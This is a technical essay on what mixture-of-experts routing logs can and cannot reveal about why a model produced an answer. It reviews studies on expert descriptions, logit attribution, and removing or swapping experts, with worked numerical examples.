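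The scorers also had different instructions. Herbst and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer on whether the marked tokens matched the description. Lasy and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 4, warned against false positives, and told the scorer not to count a shared word or general subject as a match. They then counted any score of 2 or more as a yes, which includes plausible but incomplete matches, so their test was less strict than the instructions suggest. The teams also used different language models. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

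Both tests are easier in one respect than reading a log. Herbst and colleagues' inactive snippets were other experts' strongest examples, and Lasy and colleagues' were snippets in which the expert never ran. Such snippets are unusual. An expert that ran on a random eighth of all tokens would miss a whole 32-token snippet only 1.4% of the time. In a log, an expert mostly runs on some words of a sentence and not on their neighbours, and neither test measures whether a description can distinguish the words it ran on from those it didn't.

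### Using a description to read one log entry

For gpt-oss-20b, one version of Lasy and colleagues' descriptions had an average F1 of 0.495, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. In a test with 15 active and 85 inactive snippets, these averages correspond to about 9.6 correct picks and 10.8 wrong ones, or 13% of the inactive snippets. These counts are approximate because precision and recall are averaged over many experts.

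The model has 24 × 32 = 768 experts, and 96 of them run for each token. If the same rates held for single tokens, a token would fit the descriptions of about 61 of the 96 experts that ran and about 86 of the 672 that did not.

An investigator who selected experts whose descriptions fit would therefore pick more experts that didn't run than experts that did, and would miss more than a third of the experts in the log. The figures for a single token are probably worse, because the scorer could accept a snippet if only one of its marked tokens matched.

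Longer descriptions also make it easier to find something that fits a token the reader already knows. Suppose expert 17's description covers country names, electronic components and verbs after "will". Someone who finds expert 17 in the row for "France" will naturally pick country names, because they have already seen the token. Lengthening the descriptions also brings little benefit after a point. When Lasy and colleagues went from 25 to 45 features per expert, the descriptions grew by about 90 tokens and the score rose by only about 0.03.

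Short descriptions often fail to distinguish one expert from another. Of the 64 descriptions that Herbst and colleagues list for layer 4 of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, more than 20 begin with "mid-word", "sub-word" or a close variant. The description of expert 32 is "mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns", and that of expert 38 is "mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms". With descriptions this similar, a reader learns little from seeing one of these experts in a log rather than the other.

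Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, use a check that would expose such descriptions. They test whether a description fits its own unit's examples better than a description borrowed from another unit does. They applied the check to individual numbers in a layer's output, not to whole experts. A standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.268, while an ordinary model scored 0.375. When they gave each expert an output number that no other expert could change, the score rose to 0.523. These results don't measure how well people can describe experts in existing models, but the check would be easy to add to either team's test.

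A description based on strong activations may also fail for an ordinary log entry. An OLMoE expert that receives an even share of two million tokens processes about 250,000 of them. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested its description using the 40 snippets with the largest contributions, or one peak per 6,250 tokens. The log records all 250,000 selections without marking the strong ones, so a description that fits the peaks exactly might be irrelevant to nearly all the others.

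The two accounts are compatible if an expert makes its largest contributions in one kind of situation but also processes many other kinds of token, as the LaTeX expert seems to do. Researchers could test this more widely by scoring both kinds of description separately on weak, medium and strong contributions from the same experts. The many-features account is the safer guide for someone who has only a log, because Lasy and colleagues tested their descriptions on ordinary selections, which make up most log entries.

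Even a well-tested description may not hold for another kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. In one collection of sentences, those that activated the neuron most suggested that it responded to song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia suggested a different meaning, and those from books a third. Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both tested their descriptions on the Pile, so using those descriptions to interpret a log from a medical chatbot or a coding assistant would require a new test on that kind of text.

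To tell whether a log entry resembles the strong examples a description is based on, an investigator would have to measure how much the expert contributed.

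## How much each selected expert contributed to the output

The simplest measure of how much an expert contributed is the length of the vector it added to the hidden state:

contribution size = routing weight × length of the expert's output vector

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Suppose a layer runs two experts for "is" in "The capital of France is". Expert A has a routing weight of 0.7 and an output of length 1. Expert B has a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 5.

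A: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

B: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

Expert B moves the hidden state about twice as far as expert A, although the router gave B less than half as much weight. Herbst and colleagues used the distance an expert moves the hidden state to find the strongest examples for their expert descriptions, because a selected expert may still contribute little to the output.

### Routing weight as a stand-in

Some studies measure an expert's influence by its routing weight alone. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) averages each expert's weight over every token of the prompt and answer, and uses this average to measure how responsible the expert was for the output. This works only if experts with high weights don't produce much shorter output vectors than the others.

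Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, found that routers usually select the experts that produce longer output vectors. Ahrac and colleagues studied the two matrices, called gate and up, that each expert applies to the hidden state in its first step. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through three models and measured the size of the results at each title's last token. In all three models, an expert's results were larger for tokens for which its router score was higher.

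Ahrac and colleagues standardised the measurements separately for each expert, so the result shows that expert B responds more strongly when its own score is higher, but B's outputs could still always be five times as long as A's. They also compared selected with unselected experts on the same tokens, and the results differed between models. The table gives the average difference in standardised units and the number of layers in which it was positive.

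| Model | Gate | Up |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.29 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 (48 of 48) | −0.01 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 (22 of 40) | +0.28 (39 of 40) |

An expert's output also depends on a third matrix, which these measurements don't cover. Logging the routing weights would be better than leaving them out, but they would still be a rough guide to how much each expert contributed.

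### Which word a contribution favours

Length doesn't show whether a contribution made "Paris" more likely. For that, researchers use direct logit attribution, which estimates how far a contribution raised or lowered the score of one particular word. (These scores, also called logits, are the numbers that the model turns into probabilities for the next token.)

The method relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state and doesn't replace it. The final hidden state is therefore a sum of the token's starting vector, the outputs of attention and the contributions of the experts. The model rescales this sum, a step called normalisation, and takes its dot product with a vector for each word in the vocabulary to get that word's score. Direct logit attribution does the same with a single contribution:

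attribution to "Paris" = (contribution ÷ scale of the final hidden state) · (vector for "Paris")

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the scale is 1, and the vectors for "Paris" and "Lyon" are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Expert A's output is (1, 0) and expert B's is (−3, 4), which have lengths 1 and 5 as before.

| | Contribution | Attribution to "Paris" | Attribution to "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | (0.7, 0) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
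| Expert B | (−0.9, 1.2) | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Both | (−0.2, 1.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Expert B makes the larger contribution and lowers the score of "Paris". The two experts together raise it by 0.8, but they raise "Lyon" by 2.2, so the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" are multiplied by e^(0.8 − 2.2), which cuts them to about a quarter of what they were. An attribution to one word therefore means little without the attributions to its competitors. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that these attributions add up as scores but not as probabilities, and proposes a more elaborate calculation whose parts add up to the change in probability.

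### The linear approximation

Direct logit attribution is an approximation because it keeps the scale fixed in the rescaling step. The scale depends on the whole hidden state, so removing a contribution would change it. Keeping it fixed makes the calculation linear, so the attributions add up.

The error can be large. Suppose the final hidden state is (3, 4), the model divides it by its length, and the vector for "Paris" is now (0, 10). The score is 10 × 4/5 = 8. An expert that contributed (3, 0) gets an attribution of zero, because its contribution is perpendicular to the vector for "Paris". But without that expert, the hidden state would be (0, 4), its length would be 4, and the score would be 10. The expert lowered the score by 2 by making the hidden state longer.

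*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small, an older model without experts. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), it compared the attribution to the correct next token with the exact effect of subtracting the head's output from the final hidden state. The average gap was 49% of the average exact effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a copy of the model retrained to work without normalisation, the gap was zero. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for experts. An investigator can avoid the error with little computation by subtracting the expert's contribution from the final hidden state and repeating only the last step.

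This kind of attribution still leaves out what later layers do to the expert's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that later attention may amplify or cancel a contribution, so even the sign of the attribution may be wrong. A later feed-forward network may also turn a contribution that favoured no particular word into one that favours the answer, which no linear method can detect. The paper is about attention heads, but an expert also adds a vector that later layers and their routers read.

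These omissions matter most for experts in early layers. If an expert ran on an earlier token, direct logit attribution omits its entire contribution. For example, the model computes the score for "Paris" from the final hidden state at "is". Expert 17 at layer 20 ran on "France", so its output isn't part of the sum that makes up that hidden state, and it can affect "Paris" only through attention in a later layer. Direct logit attribution therefore assigns it a contribution of zero, even if the model would have failed without it.

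### The trigger-target test

Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution to check whether experts match their descriptions. They picked ten experts at random from each of OLMoE's layers 4, 9 and 14. They had a language model write 20 prompts for each expert based on its description, then checked the prompts by hand. Every prompt has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". One prompt for an expert on role-playing games reads "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", and its target is "mana".

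The team then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their attribution to the target. The expert usually ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight.

The top-eight result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token and the other 56 have an attribution of zero. Any expert that raised the target's score at all will therefore be in the top eight. Ranking first is better evidence, because an expert picked at random from the eight that ran would rank first only one time in eight.

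For comparison, the team tested each expert on prompts written for other experts in its layer. In 80% of these cases the router didn't select the expert, and its attribution to the target was close to zero. A router that picked eight of 64 experts at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, so the 80% rate is no higher than chance would produce. The useful comparison is with the matched prompts, on which the router consistently selected the expert. The descriptions evidently predict selection on prompts written to fit them. Those prompts are clean, deliberate examples, and the test doesn't measure how often the same experts run on text unrelated to their descriptions.

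Layer 4, which supplied a third of the experts, is also a problem. Herbst and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that reading early-layer vectors in terms of output words is noisy and inaccurate, so they rely on later layers.

I think the test Herbst and colleagues ran measures attribution, and that they overstate it by presenting it as causal evidence. They ran the model normally and measured what each expert added, without removing or altering any expert. If an expert adds 2 points to the score of "room" and "room" is 10 points ahead of every other word, losing those 2 points would not directly change the answer. Later layers might also make up for the missing contribution or be disrupted by its absence, and only removing the expert would show which.

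### One expert out of six

Attribution would be much simpler if a single expert produced nearly all of the expert output at each layer. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue that this is roughly true of DeepSeekMoE, which runs six of 64 routed experts per token. They calculated the hidden state after each layer twice, once with all six experts' contributions and once with only the highest-weighted expert's. The cosine similarity of the two hidden states was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Converting each into a next-word prediction also gave nearly the same result.

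However, both hidden states include everything the earlier layers and attention already added, and this common part can make them similar whatever the experts contribute. For example, the common part might be (10, 0), while the top expert contributes (0, 2) and the other five together contribute (0, −3).

top expert only: (10, 0) + (0, 2) = (10, 2)

all six experts: (10, 0) + (0, −1) = (10, −1)

The cosine similarity of (10, 2) and (10, −1) is 0.96 because they share a large first component, even though the top expert alone pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction from the six experts together. A fairer test would compare the experts' contributions before adding this common part.

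When Chaudhari and colleagues let only the top expert run, perplexity rose by just 5% on three kinds of text. This is better evidence than their other result because they changed the computation and looked at the predictions, so the common part can't explain it. It suggests that the five lower-weighted experts are often dispensable in this model, at least for ordinary text.

The lower-weighted experts may still matter for any given answer, because perplexity is an average. The same 5% rise would occur if 19 tokens out of 20 kept their probabilities and the twentieth token's probability fell to 38% of its former value. If that token were "Paris", the lower-weighted experts would have mattered a great deal.

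### Different work inside the same expert

Measuring an expert's contribution doesn't show how the expert produced it. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B contains 768 neurons. Lo and colleagues describe neurons as behaving like small experts. Each neuron has a fixed output vector and an activity that depends on the hidden state. The expert's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activity. Two requests can therefore use the same expert with the same routing weight but rely on different neurons inside it.

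Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their importance score for a neuron applies the idea of contribution size one level down:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activity)²) × length of the neuron's output vector

Suppose an expert runs on two tokens with a routing weight of 0.2 each time, and one of its neurons has an output vector of length 0.5. If the neuron's activity is 3 on one token and 4 on the other, its importance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) × 0.5 = 0.5.

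They used this score to compare nine kinds of text. Across all six models, samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Two random sets would share about 6%.

The router alone could produce such a pattern by sending different kinds of text to different experts. To check, Zhou and colleagues counted how many important neurons each expert had for each kind of text. If an expert has 100 for medicine and 60 for code, the two kinds of text can share at most 60 important neurons, and they would share all 60 if the expert ranked its neurons in the same order for both. The table compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected if the rankings were identical, averaged over all pairs of different kinds of text.

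| Model | Overlap if experts ranked neurons the same way | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29% | 16% |
| OLMoE | 40% | 24% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 49% | 15% |

The measured overlap is well below the prediction in every model. So when medical text and code go to the same expert, they tend to use different neurons within it, and a log of expert numbers would show the same entry for both.

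The format of a text matters too. Zhou and colleagues found an average overlap of 35% between multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject or in the same language. When the format also matched, the overlap was 61% to 67%. An investigator who has established what an expert does in medical exam questions therefore can't assume that it does the same in a conversation with a patient.

The neurons that matter for a subject are concentrated in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues looked for experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that were important for only one kind of text. For each kind, these experts made up 13% to 23% of a layer and held 66% to 83% of such neurons. The router also selected these experts more often for their own kind of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they accounted for 40% of expert selections for that kind and 14% for other kinds. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures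 were 27% and 23%, so a log entry for one of these experts is almost no evidence of the text's subject.

This may explain why the counting studies disagreed. An expert can be used more for some subjects than others and still handle many, using different neurons for different subjects. But the importance score measures size and ignores direction. Two neurons with high scores may cancel each other out, and neither necessarily affects the word the model outputs.

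### The rest of the sum

Experts are only some of the sources that add to the hidden state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts, the final hidden state at "is" is the sum of 433 vectors:

1 starting vector + 48 attention outputs + (48 × 8) expert contributions = 433

A routing log shows which experts produced 384 of these vectors, but it doesn't record the vectors' values. It has no entry for the other 49. In a model with shared experts, each layer adds at least one more vector that the log leaves out.

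The number of vectors doesn't show how much each source matters. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the length of the experts' contribution with that of attention's in two models with different routing arrangements. The experts' contribution averaged 40% of the length of attention's in one model, ranging from 14.5% to 72% by layer, and 148% in the other. This ratio evidently varies a lot between models and between layers of one model, so nobody can infer it from the architecture.

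The hidden state also limits how much of the output any one layer's experts can account for. Whichever experts the router picks at layer 20, layer 21 receives everything the first 19 layers added, along with the new contributions. If the hidden state already strongly favoured "Paris" before layer 20, the experts there may have had little effect on the output. The log entry would look the same if their contributions had been decisive.

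### What a log would have to add

Two extra numbers per entry, the contribution's length and its attribution to the token the model wrote next, would be enough for a basic attribution. The request about France has 20,736 entries, so at two bytes per number this would add about 83 kilobytes to the 20-kilobyte log.

The log should hold the same two numbers for the starting vector and the attention outputs, which would take another 11 kilobytes. The attributions at each token would then add up to the score of the next token, apart from rounding, so an auditor could check that nothing was missing. Explaining why the model wrote "Paris" and not "Lyon" would also require the attributions to "Lyon".

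The engine can't calculate these attributions as it goes along, because the next token and the final scale aren't determined until the last layer has finished. It would have to keep all 433 vectors in memory until then. At 2,048 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, that takes about 1.8 megabytes for each token being processed, which is manageable for one request but could burden a busy server.

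Someone who has the model's parameters could instead use a record of the hidden state just before the experts in each layer. From this they could recompute the routing weights, the experts' outputs and the activity of every neuron, and find the attention outputs by subtraction. For the request about France, this record would take up 54 × 48 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 10.6 megabytes. That is about 500 times the size of the ordinary log, but much less than the 85 megabytes needed to store every expert's contribution in full.

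## Removing, swapping and randomising experts

Attribution measures what an expert added during a normal run. To find out whether the model wrote "Paris" because expert 17 ran, a researcher has to rerun the request after removing the expert, forcing the model to use a different one, or selecting experts without using the trained router. Each test changes more than the one expert, so their results mean different things.

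### What else changes in each test

The layer in the earlier example has four experts with router scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 and −1.0, and it routes to experts 1 and 2. The table gives the routing weights after different changes to expert 2.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.525 | 0.475 | – |
| Expert 2 removed, other weight kept | 0.525 | – | – |
| Expert 2 removed, other weight rescaled | 1.000 | – | – |
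| Expert 3 forced into expert 2's place | 0.870 | – | 0.130 |

If the researcher only sets expert 2's output to zero, expert 1's contribution stays the same, but the later layers may receive a hidden state unlike any that occurred in training. Predictions could get worse for that reason rather than because the model lost something expert 2 supplied. Rescaling reduces this problem but nearly doubles expert 1's contribution. Forcing in expert 3 keeps two experts running, but expert 3 has a much lower score, so expert 1's weight rises by two-thirds. To compare experts 2 and 3 alone, the researcher would have to give expert 3 the weight that expert 2 had, 0.475.

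Removing, swapping or randomising an expert changes the hidden state that later routers receive, so they may pick different experts. An experiment that lets them do so measures the full effect of the change. Routing replay holds them to their original choices, which excludes any effect that comes from later routers switching experts.

Replacing the whole router usually means training a new model, which leaves no original run to compare with. This test can therefore show whether good predictions require learned routing, but not why a model gave a particular answer.

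### Knocking out one expert

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested single prompts on their small research models, removing the highest-weighted expert in one layer at a time by setting its parameters to zero. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, the largest effect they report.

They also blocked experts, which makes the router pick others instead. Blocking an expert associated with words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

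Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak control. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random expert was almost never running. Blocking another expert that did run would have been a fairer control.

In one further test, replacing the output vector of the place-name expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. In another, pushing the router towards the time expert raised the probability of words about time on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%.

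Together these tests are good evidence that single experts can shape the output in these models. But each of these experts can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, which makes clean effects much more likely than in a model whose experts contain hundreds of neurons. Ternovtsii and Bilak say the effects may differ in models with billions of parameters.

### How often an expert runs and how much it matters

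Selections are easy to count from a log, and someone might assume that the experts selected most often are the most important. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At a given token, they ranked the experts that ran by how often the router selects each of them over a whole text collection. They set the output of the top-ranked expert to zero, without rescaling the others, and measured how much the loss (−ln p for the actual next token) rose. Then they did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. They used 200 tokens at each of five layers per model.

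If busy experts mattered more, removing them should do more damage. Engmann and colleagues expressed the difference in damage between busier and less busy experts as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. For selection frequency, d lay between −0.13 and 0.16. If the differences followed a bell curve, even 0.16 would mean that the busier expert mattered more on only about 56% of tokens. Three other statistics predicted the damage no better, including the size of an expert's activity, which Jaiswal and colleagues had found to be the best of 16 criteria for choosing experts to delete. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer met the Engmann team's criterion. The samples were large enough to reveal a strong relationship but could have missed a weak one.

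The routing weight at the token itself did slightly better. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the highest-weighted expert did more damage than removing the lowest-weighted one (d = 0.23). Engmann and colleagues treat this as the only real signal, but the evidence for it is weak. They dismissed an almost equal effect in Qwen1.5-MoE (d = 0.22) because a second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.036. The same test gave 0.019 for the OLMoE result, which is also above their threshold of 0.01 for that test.

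Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, counted how often the router selected each of Mixtral's 256 experts on 20 prompts. He also measured how sensitive the loss was to a small change in each expert's row of the router. On average, it took more than 150 experts to cover 80% of the selections but only 52 to 58 to cover 80% of the sensitivity.

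Part of this gap comes from how the two measures are defined. Every layer selects two experts per token, so selections can't concentrate in a few layers. Even if each layer always picked the same two experts, it would take 52 experts to cover 80% of the selections, and with perfectly even use it would take 205. Sensitivity can concentrate in a few layers, and in Mixtral it was concentrated in the final ones. The real difference between frequency and sensitivity is therefore smaller than the difference in the raw numbers.

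Other researchers have linked particular experts to how models respond to harmful requests.

### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, give the two properties separate names. A domain expert is one that the router prefers for a certain kind of text, and a driver expert is one whose disturbance changes the output. They identify domain experts with this score:

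score = (share of inputs on which the expert runs) × (1 − average of −p ln p)

Here p is the expert's routing weight. The second factor should reward experts that the router picks with confidence, but it also rewards those with very low weights. At a weight of 0.9, −p ln p is 0.095, and at 0.02 it is 0.078, so the expert with almost no weight counts as slightly more certain.

To find driver experts, Hu and colleagues added a disturbance of size 1 to the router's scores and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. They did not remove any experts. They then multiplied the scores of chosen experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 before the router selected experts. The table gives the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems that each model solved.

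| | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal routing | 80.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Domain experts raised | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| Domain experts lowered | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Driver experts raised | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| Driver experts lowered | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |

Lowering driver experts reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and lowering domain experts reduced it by 1 to 3. This fits the view that an expert's preference for a subject is distinct from its influence on the answer. On MMLU, however, none of the changes moved accuracy by much more than two points.

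In the original paper, the two rows for raised experts are identical to four decimals, so one may be a copy of the other. On an emotion-recognition test, the paper's text and its table assign Mixtral's two lowered results to opposite groups of experts. Neither results table has a row for random experts with the same scaling, which would show whether the chosen ones were special. Because the scaling comes before selection, it can change which experts run as well as their weights.

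### Swapping experts on a single request

Few researchers have swapped experts on individual requests. Two studies from 2026 come closest, and both measure the next token's probability or score, not the complete answer.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, started with correct solutions that the models had written to hard mathematics problems. At one token and one layer, they replaced the selected experts with another set of the same size, recalculated the weights and let the rest of the model run freely. They tried 32 alternative sets, all drawn from the 32 experts with the highest scores, and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

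| Average probability with the alternative sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's own choice | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

So for nearly four tokens in five, the model would very probably have written the same thing with different experts in that layer. The share was similar when the team swapped experts in the first layer (76%) or a middle one (73%), but it was only 53% in OLMoE's last layer. The alternative sets could include some of the original experts, so replacing every original expert might have had larger effects.

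On the least certain tokens, the choice of experts clearly matters, and the router's choices look average. Its own set was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of these tokens, against 3% by chance, but it was among the best ten on 36.7%, against 30% by chance. Yoon and colleagues conclude from the first figure that the router chooses badly there. However, picking the best of 33 sets after seeing the results would produce a gap between that set and the router's even if the router were choosing sensibly. A follow-up gives better evidence that the choices could improve. The team retrained only the last layer's router on such comparisons, and this changed how often two of the models solved competition problems.

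In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made smaller swaps. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B on 158 multiple-choice questions. In one to three layers, they replaced one of the eight experts selected for the last prompt token with a high-scoring expert that the router had not selected. The model recalculated the routing weights. They then measured the change in the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers.

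The average change was 0.08 to 0.12 in Qwen, depending on the set of questions, and 0.23 to 0.30 in Gemma. If the odds favour one answer over another by 3 to 1, a change of 0.1 against the favoured answer lowers them to about 2.7 to 1, and a change of 0.3 lowers them to about 2.2 to 1. A typical swap would therefore change the answer only when the two were already almost equally likely.

Xu and colleagues also repeated swaps of two or three experts on 24 questions while holding the later layers' experts fixed. Without this constraint, at least one later layer switched experts in 92% of the swaps in Qwen and 84% in Gemma. Holding the experts fixed reduced the average effect only slightly, to 91% of its former size in Qwen and 93% in Gemma.

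The switches still mattered for individual swaps. A gradient-based prediction method was almost exact when the later experts were fixed. When they could change, its average error was about 50% of the average effect in Qwen and 30% in Gemma. Later switches probably strengthen some effects and weaken others, so they nearly cancel out on average. Anyone who reports the effect of one swap should therefore say whether the later routers could choose different experts.

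The effects of swapping several experts do not simply add up. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each swap separately, then used the sums of these effects to look for the five most influential of 32 combinations. They found 69% of them in Qwen and 77% in Gemma.

### When removing an expert changes nothing

Suppose that "Paris" would trail "Lyon" by one point without experts A and B, and that each expert improves its margin by two points. "Paris" then leads by three with both experts present. It still leads by one if either is removed, so the model writes "Lyon" only when both are removed. Removing each expert in a separate test would suggest that neither mattered to the answer, although together they decided it.

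Other parts of the model can also compensate for the removal. For example, a later expert may receive the changed hidden state and add what A would have added. With the identical pair that Jin and colleagues describe, a forced swap does not change the output, even though the original expert did the computation and its parameters would have been the ones updated in training.

Engmann and colleagues looked for redundancy in OLMoE by removing more and more of the eight experts selected for one token at one layer, starting with the highest-weighted. The table gives the average rise in loss over 500 tokens.

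| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise in loss of 0.083 lowers a token's probability by 8%, and one of 0.431 lowers it by 35%. So in layer 9 or earlier, the model could usually do without seven of its eight experts, even though the one left had the lowest weight.

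Engmann and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. That is plausible, but the early experts may instead contribute little to the next token. Removing one expert moved the hidden state 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. Removing the eighth expert as well would help distinguish the two explanations. If the loss still barely rose, the eighth expert couldn't have been compensating for the other seven.

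The result also affects how to interpret pruning studies, in which developers delete experts to save memory and then usually retrain the model. Developers often use routing statistics to choose which experts to delete. If a layer can lose almost any expert without much harm, almost any selection rule will appear to work. A pruned model's good performance is therefore weak evidence that the deleted experts had contributed nothing.

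An expert that is redundant at one token may not be redundant over a whole request. Wang, Xu and colleagues seriously damaged DeepSeek-V2-Lite by suppressing its standing committee in a single layer. Engmann and colleagues studied the same model but changed one token at a time and measured only the prediction made at that token. Suppressing an expert at every token would also remove its contributions to earlier tokens, which attention passes on to later ones.

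### A fixed table in place of the router

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, trained models in which a fixed table, rather than a router, assigns every vocabulary entry to one expert. The expert still reads the full hidden state. Only one expert runs per token, so there are no other weights to rescale.

The table below compares models trained on Reddit discussions. Each model except the first has one layer with 64 experts. Lower perplexity is better.

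| How the layer picks an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model without experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router, as in the Switch Transformer | 23.65 |
| Learned router that reads only the token | 23.43 |
| Table that balances the load | 23.16 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Table that puts similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Table based on position in the text | 25.07 |

A random table beat the learned router, though the learned router won some other comparisons. It scored 23.00 against 23.21 with five layers of 16 experts each, and 31.76 against 32.32 on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,000 words (lower is better). These models were small by current standards, and routers have changed since, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to predict well even when its tokens are divided arbitrarily among experts.

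The experts in a finished model aren't necessarily interchangeable. Each expert in these models learned from its own tokens, so shuffling the table after training would send it tokens it had never processed.

Sending similar tokens to the same expert made the model worse. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions and so benefit from separate experts. This fits Lasy and colleagues' later argument that unrelated features interfere less when they share an expert.

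In another test, the table picked the expert according to the actual next token, and perplexity fell to 1.97. Nobody could use such a model, because it needs to know that token in advance, but the result shows how much the choice of expert can determine the output when it adds information that the rest of the model lacks. When the table used an ordinary model's guess at the next token instead, perplexity was 25.02, slightly worse than with no experts.

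Most of the large models released since then have kept learned routers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses fixed tables in its first three layers. According to the documentation of FlashInfer, a software library for running models, these tables only pick the experts. The experts' weights still come from the router's scores, so context can change how much each expert contributes.

The log entries for these layers contain no information beyond the token, but they are useful for checking the log. An auditor could look up each token of the text in the published tables and compare the results with the log, without running the model.

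### The earlier dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about attention weights, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. Many had taken a high weight on a word as a sign that the model relied on it. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not explanation* found that attention weights did not predict the effect of changing the corresponding inputs. Engmann and colleagues cite that paper and see the same mistake in treating selection frequency as a sign of how much a model relies on an expert, since the frequency did not predict the effect of removing the expert.

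Redundancy also limits this kind of test for attention. A model may have relied on one word when another would have served equally well, in which case perturbing the first word would change nothing. The test shows that attention weights are a poor guide to the effect of a change, but it does not show that they have no bearing on how the model reached its answer.

Routing logs have one advantage over attention weights, because an expert that the router didn't select contributes nothing at that token, whereas ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight. However, a log lists only the experts' IDs, without a weight for each.

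Engmann and colleagues also mention Adebayo and colleagues' work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. These maps stayed much the same even when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Anyone who explains answers from routing logs could similarly test their method on a model that routes with a random table. If the explanations sounded just as convincing there, their plausibility would not depend on what a router had learned.

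### From an average to one answer

Most of these results are averages, which can be misleading about a single answer. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven experts from OLMoE's last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, so at least half of the tokens kept 98% or more of their probability. But for one token in twenty, the loss rose by 2.6 or more, so those tokens kept at most 7% of their probability. If "Paris" were one of them, the experts in that layer would have been decisive despite the small median rise.

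Finding out whether expert 17 affected the answer requires testing the request itself. An investigator would first rerun the request several times unchanged, replaying the recorded experts, to measure how much the result varies from rounding alone. They would then remove or swap expert 17 and compare the probabilities of "Paris" as well as the output words, since the words are sampled partly at random.

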